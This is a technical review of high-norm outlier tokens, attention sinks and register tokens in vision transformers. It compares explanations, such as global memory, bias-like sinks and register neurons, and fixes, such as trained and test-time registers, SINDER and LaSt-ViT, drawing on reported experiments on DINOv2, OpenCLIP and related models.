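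Convolutions may well explain the probe's 37.84% accuracy on normal tokens, but its 100% accuracy on the top 2% of tokens by norm may have a simpler explanation. PVT-b2 ends with a 7 × 7 grid, so the top 2% is about one token per image. If that token is always in the same corner, for example, the probe can reach 100% by learning to predict that corner whenever the norm is very high. This would also fit the steady rise in accuracy, because a stricter selection would leave fewer positions to choose from. Counting the positions where these tokens occur would show whether this is happening. Until someone does that, the 100% is weak evidence that PVT uses its outliers to store spatial structure.

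### Global information or texture?

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) dispute that outliers mainly hold global information. They trained sparse autoencoders on DINOv2's tokens and had a vision-language model describe the image patches that most activated each feature. Features from outliers mostly matched backgrounds and textures, so the researchers called outliers a "texture sink". They also switched off the five most active features in the outliers and measured how similar the model's patch representations remained. The similarity fell by only 0.31%.

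The experiment treated the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in layer 8 of DINOv2-Small as outliers. But Darcet and colleagues found no outliers in this size of DINOv2, and neither did *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% figure from DINOv2-g, where it came from a cut-off between two separate groups of tokens. In a model without two such groups, the same percentage only selects tokens at the upper end of the normal range.

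Another problem is that the labels describe a patch's pixels rather than the contents of its token. Real outliers mostly lie on plain background, so this method would give them background and texture labels even if they stored only the identity of the aircraft. Varma and colleagues checked the labels by projecting the activations into CLIP's space, and the features were organised similarly. They also acknowledge that their results may not extend to other layers or larger models. Repeating the experiment on DINOv2-g would be a much better test of the texture hypothesis.

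The small effect of switching off features also contrasts with a result from OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, which has real outliers. When Jiang and colleagues prevented these outliers from forming, the model's zero-shot performance on ImageNet dropped by about 20%. The model evidently depends on something these tokens provide, though not necessarily the global information that probes find in them.

### Which of the original claims survive?

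Later evidence largely supports the original description of high-norm tokens in DINOv2-g. These tokens lie on redundant patches, have lost much of their local information and contain more information about the whole image than normal tokens do. High-norm tokens in DeiT3-M and OpenCLIP-B are also linked to redundant patches and are more useful than normal tokens for classifying images, but the loss of position information is clear only in DINOv2-g. None of these findings applies reliably to Swin or PVT.

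The size threshold is supported only for DINOv2, because across model families training method matters at least as much as size. Artifacts are not always high-norm tokens, though DINOv2-L is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. When checking a new model, it is best to plot the norms at several layers before choosing a cut-off, and to look at the attention map separately.

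## Why do high-norm tokens arise?

Researchers have proposed five explanations for high-norm tokens. Several can be true at once because they partly answer different questions, such as what the tokens do for the model, which weights produce them and why they appear in the background. The main disagreement is about whether the model uses the image-specific information in a high-norm token or would work just as well with a constant vector in its place.

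### Storage for information about the whole image

Darcet and colleagues proposed that the model uses the tokens of redundant patches as a global memory. Their probing results are consistent with this, but probes can't show whether later layers use the information in an outlier, as they must if it works as memory. A better test is to replace the outlier's image-specific content with a constant and check whether the model still performs well.

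### Attention that has to go somewhere

Something similar happens in language models. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that beyond the first two layers, language models attend heavily to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The paper calls these tokens attention sinks and attributes them to the softmax, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1. The head therefore has to attend to something even when no token is relevant.

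Suppose a head gives all 197 tokens of a ViT a score of 0. Each token then has a weight of 1/197, and the head adds the average of all the value vectors to the residual stream, whether or not that is useful. If one token has a score of 10 instead, its weight rises to 0.99. If that token's value vector is also close to zero, the head adds almost nothing.

Xiao and colleagues had Llama-2-13B predict the text of a book while it could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the book along with the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the content of the original tokens hardly mattered.

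*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that sink tokens contain a few enormous entries. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was about 2,000, compared with a median of 0.2. A short text had at most four such entries among about 40,000, always in the same two dimensions. They appeared suddenly in a single layer.

Sun and colleagues then overwrote these four entries in the layer where they first appeared. Setting them to zero lowered the model's average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. The model therefore needs large values there, but they don't have to depend on the text.

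This is how a bias term behaves, such as the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. If $s$ is the sink, the output of a head for token $i$ is

$$A_{is}v_s + \sum_{j\neq s}A_{ij}v_j$$

When $v_s$ is the same for every input, the first term adds a fixed bias vector, scaled by the attention weight. Sun and colleagues also trained language models with an extra learned key and value in each head, which provides this bias directly. These models did not develop massive activations.

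They found massive activations in many ViTs too, though less often than in language models. The activations appeared in fixed dimensions but on different patches from image to image, and again acted as constants. They concluded that register tokens also act as constants, and offered this as an alternative to the idea that registers collect information about the image.

*Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) tested this conclusion by replacing the registers after every layer. The table gives a linear classifier's ImageNet accuracy (%) for two small models.

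| Replacement for the registers | DINOv2-S with registers | DINOv3-S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 62.0 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 25.4 |
| Average over images | 67.0 | 62.1 |
| Noise with the same mean and variance | 67.0 | 62.0 |
| Registers from other images | 67.8 | 62.0 |

Only zeros did any harm, probably because later layers never normally receive zero vectors at those positions. Mean-ablating [CLS] in the same way reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so the test does detect image-specific information when a model depends on it. Parodi and colleagues got the same pattern with the Base models. But without registers, DINOv2-S has no real outliers and DINOv2-B has almost none, so the result may not apply to the large models in which Darcet and colleagues discovered the outliers.

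### The neurons that create outliers

Jiang and colleagues investigated how a ViT produces sinks by tracking the largest patch norm through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, averaged over 1,000 images. The norm jumped after the layer 6 MLP, and [CLS] began attending strongly to single patches immediately afterwards.

They then compared how active that MLP's neurons were on the strongest outlier and on a random ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the outlier. When they plotted some of these neurons' activations across the image, the activations matched the positions of all the outliers, not just the strongest one.

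To find such neurons automatically, they used a simple algorithm:

1. In each image $I_i$, collect the set $O_i$ of positions where the token's norm exceeds 75.
2. For every neuron $n$ in every layer $\ell$ up to layer 5, average the activation $a_{\ell,n}$ over the outlier positions and then over all $M$ images:

$$\bar a_{\ell,n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_i|}\sum_{p\in O_i} a_{\ell,n}(I_i,p)$$

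3. Keep the ten neurons with the highest averages.

Jiang and colleagues call these neurons "register neurons". They search only the layers before layer 6 because they are looking for neurons that act before the outliers emerge. Changing these neurons also changes the activations in layer 6.

A high average only shows that the neurons are active where outliers form. To test whether the neurons cause the outliers, the researchers took each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copied it to a chosen patch and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The chosen patch developed a high norm and received strong attention from [CLS], while the original outliers disappeared. The researchers could also arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart.

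The same procedure had no effect with random neurons, even when the researchers gave them the high activations of the register neurons. So the direction a neuron writes to in the residual stream matters as well as the size of its activation. The register neurons they examined had unusually large output weights in a few dimensions, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that massive activations occur in fixed dimensions.

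DINOv2-L gave similar results. Outliers appeared at the MLP of layer 17, where fewer than 25 neurons were consistently very active on them. The researchers could move the outliers by editing 45 neurons.

Moving outliers also confirmed that these tokens lose their local content. OpenAI's CLIP often misclassifies an object that has a different object's name written on it. It made this mistake on 50.5% of about 1,000 such images. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches with the writing, the error rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they masked the writing in the image (7.6%).

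Setting the register neurons to zero, so that no outliers formed, lowered OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 71.3% to 55.6%, a relative drop of 22% (the "about 20%" mentioned earlier). To replace the outliers, the researchers used the extra blank token to which they had already moved them. For each attention head, they averaged that token's key and value over 1,000 images, then added these fixed vectors to the attention computation. This restored accuracy to 71.3% without any high-norm tokens.

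This is the best evidence that outliers act as a bias, at least in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 and for classification. It also shows why probes can mislead. In DINOv2-L, a probe on the extra token identified the ImageNet class 84.5% of the time, as with the original outliers. But a blank token that attends to the whole image would probably pick up this information whether or not the model needed it.

A later version of the paper adds a mathematical model of why such neurons might arise. It starts from the same idea that a head with nothing to contribute needs somewhere to put its attention. Let $u_1$ be the vector for the register neuron, $u_2$ the direction it writes to, and $W$ the task head, which turns the final representation into an answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both vectors lie in the null space of $W$, meaning that $Wu_1 = Wu_2 = 0$. Adding any amount $c$ of $u_2$ to a token $x$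 then leaves the answer unchanged:

$$W(x + c\,u_2) = Wx + c\,Wu_2 = Wx$$

The network can therefore make $c$ large enough to attract most of the attention without directly affecting the prediction. This shows that a sink can be harmless, but it does not show that training must produce one.

Research on language models also points to MLPs. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to a single channel in the input of one MLP. When that channel's value is extreme enough, a few columns of the MLP's output matrix dominate its output, and these columns have the same large entries as the massive activations. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* finds that a few "super neurons" in the MLPs contribute to attention sinks by amplifying a difference in variance that begins in the attention layers.

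### Why outliers look the same in every image

In *SINDER*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured the outliers of DINOv2-g on 500 ImageNet images. The outliers had an average norm of 434.0, compared with 57.6 for other patches, and all pointed in nearly the same direction. The average angle between two outliers in the same image was 3.1°, compared with 72.8° for all patch tokens. The average angle between the mean outliers of different images was 5.5°. Wang and colleagues concluded that outliers contain almost no local or global information about the image, and looked for their origin in the model's weights.

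The idea comes from the power method, which finds the direction a matrix stretches most by applying the matrix repeatedly. For example, a matrix might multiply a vector's first entry by 1.5 and leave the second unchanged. After ten applications, (1, 1) becomes (57.7, 1) and (1, 5) becomes (57.7, 5). The angle between the two vectors shrinks from 34° to 4°, and both become much longer.

The layers of a ViT aren't linear, so Wang and colleagues had to simplify them. They imagined an input of just one token, which always receives an attention weight of 1, so that only the value and output matrices matter. They ignored the division in layer normalisation and approximated each MLP with the linear map that best fitted its behaviour on 100,000 random inputs. Each layer then becomes a matrix $E_\ell$ plus a constant, and the matrices multiply:

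$$G_i = E_iE_{i-1}\cdots E_0$$

The leading left singular vector of $G_i$ is the direction of the longest output this product can give for an input of length 1. From about layer 20 of 40, this direction was very close to that of the real outliers, even though the calculation uses no images. Limiting the singular values of the model's weights, which limits how much they can stretch a vector, also reduced the high norms.

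The analysis predicts the direction of the outliers but not their positions. All tokens pass through the same matrices, so a purely linear model would pull every patch towards this direction, yet only about 2% of patches become outliers. Register neurons could explain why only some patches do, because a non-linear neuron can be very active on one patch and almost inactive on another. This link is plausible but indirect, since Jiang and colleagues studied a different size of DINOv2.

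Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global*, explain how outliers can look nearly identical across images and still contain information about each image. They studied the version of DINOv2-g with registers, where one register has by far the highest norm. In the second-to-last layer, the average cosine similarity between this register's vectors for different images was 0.9989. But a few huge dimensions dominated the vectors, so differences in the other dimensions would barely affect the similarity.

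Suppose two tokens share one entry of 430, and their remaining entries form two unrelated vectors of length 20. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{430^2}{430^2+20^2} \approx 0.998$$

which corresponds to an angle of less than 4°. Without the shared entry, the similarity is 0. A linear probe can learn to ignore that entry and read the rest, so Darcet and colleagues could find image information in tokens that looked constant to Wang and colleagues.

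The attention layer can do the same. Lappe and Giese found that the outlier dimensions were much smaller after the layer normalisation that precedes attention. The normalisation's learned gains can make the image-specific entries more prominent by giving little weight to the outlier dimensions, and so can the key and value matrices. Dividing by the standard deviation can't do this alone, because it shrinks every entry by the same factor.

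A token could serve both purposes if its keys depended on the huge dimensions, attracting attention, while its values depended on the others and passed on information about the image. This makes the storage account possible again, though it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

### Class information in the background

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* looks for the cause in how ViTs learn. Training on whole images rewards a good overall representation in [CLS], but doesn't specify which patch tokens should contain information about the object. Because attention connects all patches, this information can spread into background patches, which often outnumber those on the object. The paper calls this lazy aggregation.

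The paper measures it with the Point-in-Box score, the percentage of images where the patch token with the highest cosine similarity to [CLS] lies inside the object's bounding box. For ResNets, which have no [CLS], the average of the features over all positions takes its place.

| Training | ResNet | ViT | ViT with registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 68.4 | 42.7 | 41.5 |
| Image–text pairs (OpenCLIP) | 53.9 | 39.8 | 37.6 |
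| DINO | 71.1 | 45.3 | – |

The ViT scores are all below 50, so in most images the patch closest to [CLS] lies outside the object's box.

The model recognises objects by their own pixels rather than by their background, even though the background tokens resemble [CLS] more than the object tokens do. The masking experiment described earlier showed that a supervised ViT-B/16 can do without the patches most similar to [CLS]. But masking up to 70% of the patches, starting with the least similar ones, reduced accuracy by as much as 60%.

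The paper tested the role of global attention by training versions of ViT-Small in which patches could attend only to others in a small window. With windows in every layer, the Point-in-Box score rose from 50.1 to 59.8, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. With windows in only four layers, the score was 52.1 and accuracy was 71.7%. Global attention seems to contribute to the problem, though the large loss of accuracy makes the first comparison hard to interpret.

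The evidence about labels is weaker. The paper increased the patch size from 16 to 28 pixels, which reduced the share of background tokens by about 10%. Point-in-Box rose from 44 to 52, and accuracy fell from 62% to 55%. The experiment changed the patches but not the labels, so it doesn't test whether more detailed supervision would help.

Lazy aggregation is a broader phenomenon than high norms. Point-in-Box uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length, so it can't detect high norms directly. Registers removed the high-norm tokens from the supervised ViT and OpenCLIP without raising their Point-in-Box scores, and DINO's ViT has a low score without having any high-norm tokens. The supervised ViT's score was already low at the start of training and hardly changed, whereas the outliers in DINOv2-g emerged only after a third of training. The paper describes high norms as a late symptom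 of lazy aggregation, but these results mainly show that lazy aggregation can occur without them.

### Can all the accounts be true?

Much of the evidence fits one explanation. A head sometimes needs to add nothing, or to add a constant, and it can do either by putting most of its attention on one token. A few MLP neurons create such tokens by writing large values in a fixed direction, which is why outliers look alike in every image. Redundant patches suit this role because overwriting them loses little information. Sun and colleagues suggest that sinks occur on full stops and line breaks in language models for the same reason.

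*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) found two kinds of sink in DINOv2-g. In early and middle layers, most were "no-op" sinks, whose value vectors were less than a fifth as long as those of other tokens, so the heads attending to them added almost nothing. In deeper layers, they were "broadcast" sinks, whose value vectors had normal length, and the heads added nearly the same vector to every token.

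They confirmed the difference between no-op and broadcast sinks by changing the sinks' values and measuring the effect on the final patch tokens. Setting a no-op sink's value to zero had little effect, but replacing it with an ordinary token's value disrupted the patch tokens. Setting a broadcast sink's value to zero changed them substantially. Replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary token's value. These heads therefore broadcast largely the same information for every image, which supports the bias account even where sinks do add something.

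Fesser and colleagues also trained a ViT-Large with gates that let each head switch off its own output. No-op sinks fell from 0.25 per image to zero, which suggests they had formed because heads lacked an off switch. But broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image, so gating alone does not remove the need for sinks.

It is less clear why the sinks end up on patches when [CLS] is available. In DINOv2-L, DINOv2-g and a large OpenCLIP model, [CLS] was the main sink in early layers, and patches took over in later ones. One possible reason is that [CLS] has to represent the image by the final layer, so it can't stay constant. The accounts also don't explain why OpenCLIP-B has clear outliers while DINOv2-B has almost none.

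It remains unclear whether outlier tokens in the largest models store information about the image. Fesser and colleagues measured changes in patch tokens, so their test could have missed image-specific information that only [CLS] uses. In DINOv2-g with registers, Lappe and Giese found that the last layer's output for [CLS] depended more on the registers than on the patches, and differed between images accordingly. This suggests that the registers pass on information about the image. A direct test of whether the outliers in the original DINOv2-g also store such information would be to mean-ablate them and measure how well images can still be classified from [CLS].

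## How well do register tokens and their substitutes work?

When a model produces high-norm tokens, it repurposes some image patches, which lose their local content. Register tokens are extra tokens that the model can use instead. They removed the high-norm patches from every model in which Darcet and colleagues tested them, but the benefit depends heavily on the model and the task. Later methods get similar results without training a new model from scratch.

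### How a trained register works

A register starts as a learned vector that is the same for every image. The model adds its registers to the sequence after the patch embedding, so a ViT-Base/16 with four registers processes 201 tokens instead of 197. In every layer, the registers and the other tokens attend to each other. The model discards the registers after the last layer, both in training and in use, so they influence the result only through their effect on other tokens.

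Register tokens came from language processing. Burtsev and colleagues (2020) added memory tokens to a transformer in *Memory Transformer* and got better translations. Darcet and colleagues credit them with the mechanism. Their own contribution was to argue that large ViTs already use some patch tokens in a similar way, and that registers move this behaviour to tokens where it does no harm.

The experiments compare three kinds of model, each trained with and without four registers. The DeiT-III model (ViT-B) and the DINOv2 model (ViT-L) were trained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet, and the OpenCLIP model (ViT-B/16) was trained on licensed images and text from Shutterstock. The table gives results without and with registers. The first three columns show the results of linear models on frozen features, and the last shows the LOST score on PASCAL VOC 2007.

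| Model | ImageNet accuracy, % | ADE20K segmentation, % | Depth error (lower is better) | LOST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 0.511 → 0.512 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 0.702 → 0.661 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 0.378 → 0.366 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

Registers helped LOST far more than they helped the linear models. LOST starts from a single seed patch, so a few bad patches can ruin its result, but they barely change a segmentation score averaged over all patches. Even with registers, DINOv2 scored 55.4 with LOST, below the original DINO's 61.9.

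One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts from DINOv2's attention maps. Adding more kept improving ImageNet accuracy, but segmentation and depth estimation performed best with a certain number. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%, and sixteen increase it by at most 6%.

The high norms move into the registers, along with the information that probes find in outliers. A classifier identified aircraft types 73.3% of the time from one outlier in a model without registers, and 71.1% of the time from the register in a model with one. Registers help the few patches that would have become outliers, but they don't make ordinary patches more local. A probe recovered the exact position of ordinary patches 66.3% of the time without registers and 65.8% with four.

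Most of this evidence comes from one research group. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* could test registers only on DINOv2, because no OpenCLIP or DeiT-III models with registers were available. *DINO-QPM* (2026), which adapts DINOv2 models for interpretable image classification, found a significant benefit from the versions with registers.

### Why OpenCLIP gains nothing on object discovery

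When Darcet and colleagues added registers to OpenCLIP, its LOST score fell by 1.7 to 3.1 points across the three datasets they tried. They ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors but on DINOv2's keys. Their plots of OpenCLIP without registers showed clear artifacts in the keys and queries but none in the values.

The value matrix apparently filters out the outliers by mapping their direction to almost zero. LOST thus received clean vectors even without registers, which explains why registers didn't help but not why the scores fell. The models with and without registers came from separate training runs, so the drop may come from differences between the runs. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding a register to an already trained OpenCLIP model, and its LOST score on VOC 2007 went from 30.8 to 30.9.

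### Adding a register without training

Jiang and colleagues add one blank token, a vector of zeros, to the sequence and call it a test-time register. They then edit the register neurons as before, but move the outliers to this token instead of another patch, without changing the model's weights.

They compared the official DINOv2-L, the same model with a test-time register, and the official version trained with four registers:

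| Test | Original | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % | 86.3 | 86.3 | 86.7 |
| ADE20K segmentation, % | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.378 | 0.382 |
| LOST, VOC 2007 | 32.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| Overlap of attention map with object, % | 38.3 | 38.9 | 33.9 |

The test-time register provides nearly all the benefit of trained registers. The model with trained registers scores slightly higher on ImageNet, but it came from a separate training run, so the registers may not be the cause.

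For the last row, Jiang and colleagues turned the average [CLS] attention map of the last layer into a mask and compared it with hand-drawn outlines. Surprisingly, the version with trained registers had the lowest overlap of the three, although it labelled the most pixels correctly (91.4%, compared with 87.6% for both others). So a map without artifacts doesn't necessarily outline the object better. In OpenCLIP, however, the test-time register raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0%.

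One test-time register seems to be enough. The researchers spread the register neurons' activations over five blank tokens and measured what these tokens added to the others in the last attention layer. This contribution had a cosine similarity of 0.985 with that of a single register. They also merged the four trained registers into one artificial token by keeping the largest entry in each dimension, and its contribution had a similarity of 0.834 with that of the original four. Trained registers may therefore do more than hold large activations.

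The method also works inside larger systems. LLaVA-Llama-3-8B is a language model that receives its image tokens from a CLIP encoder. Adding a test-time register to the encoder removed artifacts from the language model's attention to the image and left its average score on eight benchmarks unchanged at 46.2.

A test-time register still contains a high-norm vector. To get rid of it too, Jiang and colleagues replaced the register with the fixed key $k'$ and value $v'$ described in the previous section:

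$$\text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\ \ k']}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

The attention maps of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 were about as clean as with a test-time register. Removing the high norms entirely could also make models easier to compress, because very large activations make it harder to store numbers with fewer bits. But the only performance test was zero-shot classification on ImageNet, so the effect on segmentation or object discovery is unknown.

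### Teaching an existing model to use registers

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers*, add registers to a finished model and train it briefly. They start with two copies of the model. The teacher stays frozen, and the student gets 16 new registers. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Give the teacher ten versions of an image: the original and nine copies shifted by up to 15% in each direction, some of them also mirrored.
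2. Move the teacher's patch features back to where they belong in the original image and average them.
3. Give the student the original image and train it to match the averages.

The averaging works because artifacts don't move with the image. Suppose one entry of a patch's feature should be 1, but an artifact raises it to 11 in one of the ten versions. The average is 2, so the error falls from 10 to 1. The student learns to produce the averaged features in a single pass. Training changes only its registers, position embeddings, patch embedding and last layer, and used four GPUs and no labels.

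The researchers tested segmentation from text on OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16, where the model assigns each patch to the class whose description fits it best. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the student scored 41.9%, compared with 32.2% for MaskCLIP, which reads the value vectors of the unmodified model's last layer. The registers don't account for the whole difference, because the teacher used NACLIP, a modified form of attention that favours neighbouring patches and scores 39.4% without any training. The student's gain over NACLIP is about 2.4 points.

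Gains on DINOv2 were smaller. A linear model's segmentation score on ADE20K rose from 47.8% to 48.7%, just below the 48.9% achieved with DVT, an older denoising method that assumes artifacts stay at fixed positions. This test used DINOv2-B, which has almost no high-norm tokens, so part of the gain may come from the averaging itself.

Chen and colleagues also report that artifacts in OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP generally have *lower* norms than the surrounding patches, whereas other researchers found high-norm tokens in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16. Both findings may describe the same tokens, because this method uses the last layer's value vectors for CLIP models, and OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens have unusually short value vectors.

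### Repairing the weights

SINDER, a method by Wang and colleagues, repairs a model by training it further, without adding tokens. It relies on their finding that the outliers of DINOv2-g point in a direction they can calculate from the weights. For each training image, SINDER goes through the layers until it reaches one with at least three defective tokens, meaning tokens whose alignment with that direction is more than four standard deviations from the average. It then trains the model to move each defective token towards a weighted average of its neighbours, with more weight on closer neighbours and less on those that look defective.

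SINDER changes very few numbers, to protect what the model has learned. It writes each weight matrix as $W = USV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ set directions and the diagonal matrix $S$ contains the singular values, which set how strongly the matrix stretches each direction. SINDER changes only $S$, and only in the ten layers before the defect. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million entries but only 1,000 singular values. When Wang and colleagues loosened this restriction and trained the singular values and biases of all linear layers, accuracy on ImageNet with a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 83.5% to 6.6%.

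The repair used 30,000 images and took about six hours on one V100 GPU. The table compares the result with the official DINOv2-g models. The unsupervised test uses CAUSE, a method that divides images into classes without labels.

| Test | Original | Trained registers | SINDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, % | 86.5 | 87.1 | 86.3 |
| ADE20K segmentation, % | 48.8 | 49.0 | 51.1 |
| Depth error, linear model | 0.370 | 0.367 | 0.337 |
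| Depth error, larger decoder | 0.242 | 0.234 | 0.249 |
| Unsupervised segmentation, VOC 2012, % | 55.8 | 48.9 | 62.9 |
| Unsupervised segmentation, Cityscapes, % | 31.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |

SINDER did best when a simple method worked directly with the patch tokens. Its advantage disappeared with a larger decoder, which can apparently compensate for the defects. Registers lowered the unsupervised score on VOC 2012 by almost seven points, so they don't improve every task that uses patches. SINDER smooths tokens towards their neighbours, which suits segmentation particularly well. The researchers tested it only on DINOv2.

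### Changing what [CLS] collects

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* addresses lazy aggregation, in which object information spreads into background patches. Registers don't fix this problem. The paper's method, LaSt-ViT, replaces the usual [CLS] vector during pretraining with one built from selected patches.

To select them, it treats the entries of each patch token as a signal and smooths it with a Fourier transform, which gives $\hat x_{ij}$ for patch $i$ and channel $j$. Each entry then gets a stability score, where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero:

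$$S_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_{ij}}{|\hat x_{ij} - x_{ij}| + \varepsilon}$$

An entry scores about 19 if smoothing changes it from 2.0 to 1.9, but only about 1 if smoothing changes it from 2.0 to 1.0. For each channel, the method picks the $K$ patches with the highest scores and averages their original values.

The Point-in-Box score rose from 42.7 to 55.1 for a supervised ViT, from 44.5 to 69.7 for DINO and from 39.8 to 50.1 for CLIP. High norms also disappeared. With DINO's ViT-S, object discovery on VOC 2007 reached 64.4, above LOST's 61.9. CLIP ViT-B/16's segmentation score rose from 49.0% to 75.0% on a version of PASCAL VOC without a background class, and from 3.1% to 8.3% on ADE20K.

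These last gains start from a very weak baseline. Chen and colleagues measured almost the same scores for unmodified CLIP, and in their tests MaskCLIP reached 66.6% on that version of VOC and 13.7% on ADE20K without any training. On ADE20K, reading different vectors from the original CLIP model thus worked better than pretraining a new one with LaSt-ViT.

The Fourier step is also probably not essential. The paper argues that foreground tokens vary less from channel to channel, but the order of channels in a ViT is arbitrary unless training gives it a meaning. In the paper's comparison on OpenCLIP, ordinary attention pooling scored 10.7% on VOC segmentation, taking each channel's maximum over all patches scored 71.9%, and LaSt-ViT scored 75.9%. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore comes from selecting a few patches per channel, regardless of the selection method. The stability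 score had a clearer advantage on COCO (18.5% at best, compared with 12.2%) and avoided the loss of ImageNet accuracy that taking the maximum caused.

### Which fix for which model?

| Method | What it requires | Extra work per image | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained registers | Pretraining from scratch | Under 2% with four registers | Object information in background patches |
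| Test-time register | Finding the register neurons | One token | A high-norm token outside the image |
| Attention biases | The same, plus averages over 1,000 images | One fixed key and value per head | Unknown beyond classification |
| Self-distilled registers | Short training on four GPUs | 16 tokens | Small gains on DINOv2 |
| SINDER | Six hours on one GPU | None | Slightly lower ImageNet accuracy |
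| LaSt-ViT | Pretraining from scratch | Selecting patches per channel | Supervised ViT still well below a ResNet on Point-in-Box |

A test-time register is the best first choice for inspecting an existing model because it doesn't change the weights and is easy to undo. SINDER and self-distillation change the model, so an explanation of the repaired version may not hold for the original. Self-distillation may be worth the training for anyone who needs better segmentation from CLIP. Among these methods, only LaSt-ViT has been shown to raise Point-in-Box scores.

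### Registers in current models

New models can include registers from the start at little cost, and some now do. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ViT-5*, updated the plain ViT with components from recent language models and made four registers standard. At first the registers slightly lowered accuracy:

| Version of ViT-5 | Small | Base | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No registers | 82.04 | 84.02 | 84.61 |
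| Plain registers | 81.95 | 83.90 | 84.37 |
| Registers with their own rotary positions | 82.16 | 84.16 | 84.86 |

The cause was a conflict with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position. Plain registers aren't rotated, so their similarity to a patch depends partly on where the patch is. Giving registers their own rotations, at a different frequency from those of the patches, fixed this. Registers then added 0.17 points on average, a small gain that appeared at all three model sizes. Increasing the number of registers to 16 or 64 did not further improve the Base model.

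In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) also use registers in their main model, which has 7 billion parameters. They compared four registers with attention biases and with gates on the value vectors, and some high-norm patches persisted without registers. But registers did not solve a separate problem, in which patch features gradually got worse during long training runs of models larger than ViT-Large, even as the models improved at recognising whole images. To address this, the researchers had to add a separate training phase, Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model.

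## Does a clean attention map show where the answer came from?

Registers remove the bright background patches from DINOv2's attention maps, and the resulting maps usually look right. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) turned attention maps into object masks and found that DINOv2 captured objects more clearly with registers than without. But in the largest DINOv2 models, the image patches contribute only part of the last layer's output, and often not the part that matters. A map that outlines the object neatly can therefore show little about where the answer came from.

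### The patch integration assumption

Lappe and Giese call the usual reading of these maps the *patch integration assumption*. Under this assumption, the image representation is a weighted average of the last layer's patch features, and the attention map shows the weights.

The full sum has more terms. Let $a$ be an attention weight and $v$ a value vector after the output matrix. For one head, the last attention block of a model with registers gives [CLS]

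$$o_{\text{CLS}} = \underbrace{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{patches}} a_i v_i}_{\text{patch contribution}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{registers}} a_j v_j}_{\text{register contribution}} + a_{\text{CLS}}v_{\text{CLS}} + \underbrace{o^{\text{prev}}_{\text{CLS}}}_{\text{skip connection}}$$

With several heads, the attention terms add up over heads. The map shows only the weights $a_i$ in the first sum.

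Suppose the patches in a photograph of a heron get 10% of the attention, and 8 of those 10 percentage points fall on the bird. Plotting software stretches the colours, so the bird looks as if it had received 80% of all the attention. Suppose also that the patch contribution has length 1, the register contribution length 4 and the skip connection length 10, all at right angles to one another. Deleting the patch contribution would turn their sum by only about 5°.

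The answer still comes from the image in such a case. Registers and [CLS] start out the same for every image, so any information they hold about this photograph came from patches in earlier layers. The last layer's map can't show which patches those were.

### What changes as DINOv2 gets larger

Lappe and Giese studied the four official DINOv2 models with registers, which range from small (21 million parameters) through base (86 million) and large (300 million) to giant (1.1 billion). Using photographs from the COCO dataset, they averaged the last layer's [CLS] attention over heads and compared the total on registers with the total on patches. The small and base models attended mainly to patches, while the large and giant models put more attention on registers. The giant model still attended mainly to patches for some images, but for others it ignored them almost entirely. Lappe and Giese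 don't know what distinguishes the two groups of images, so nobody can tell from a photograph alone whether its attention map is informative.

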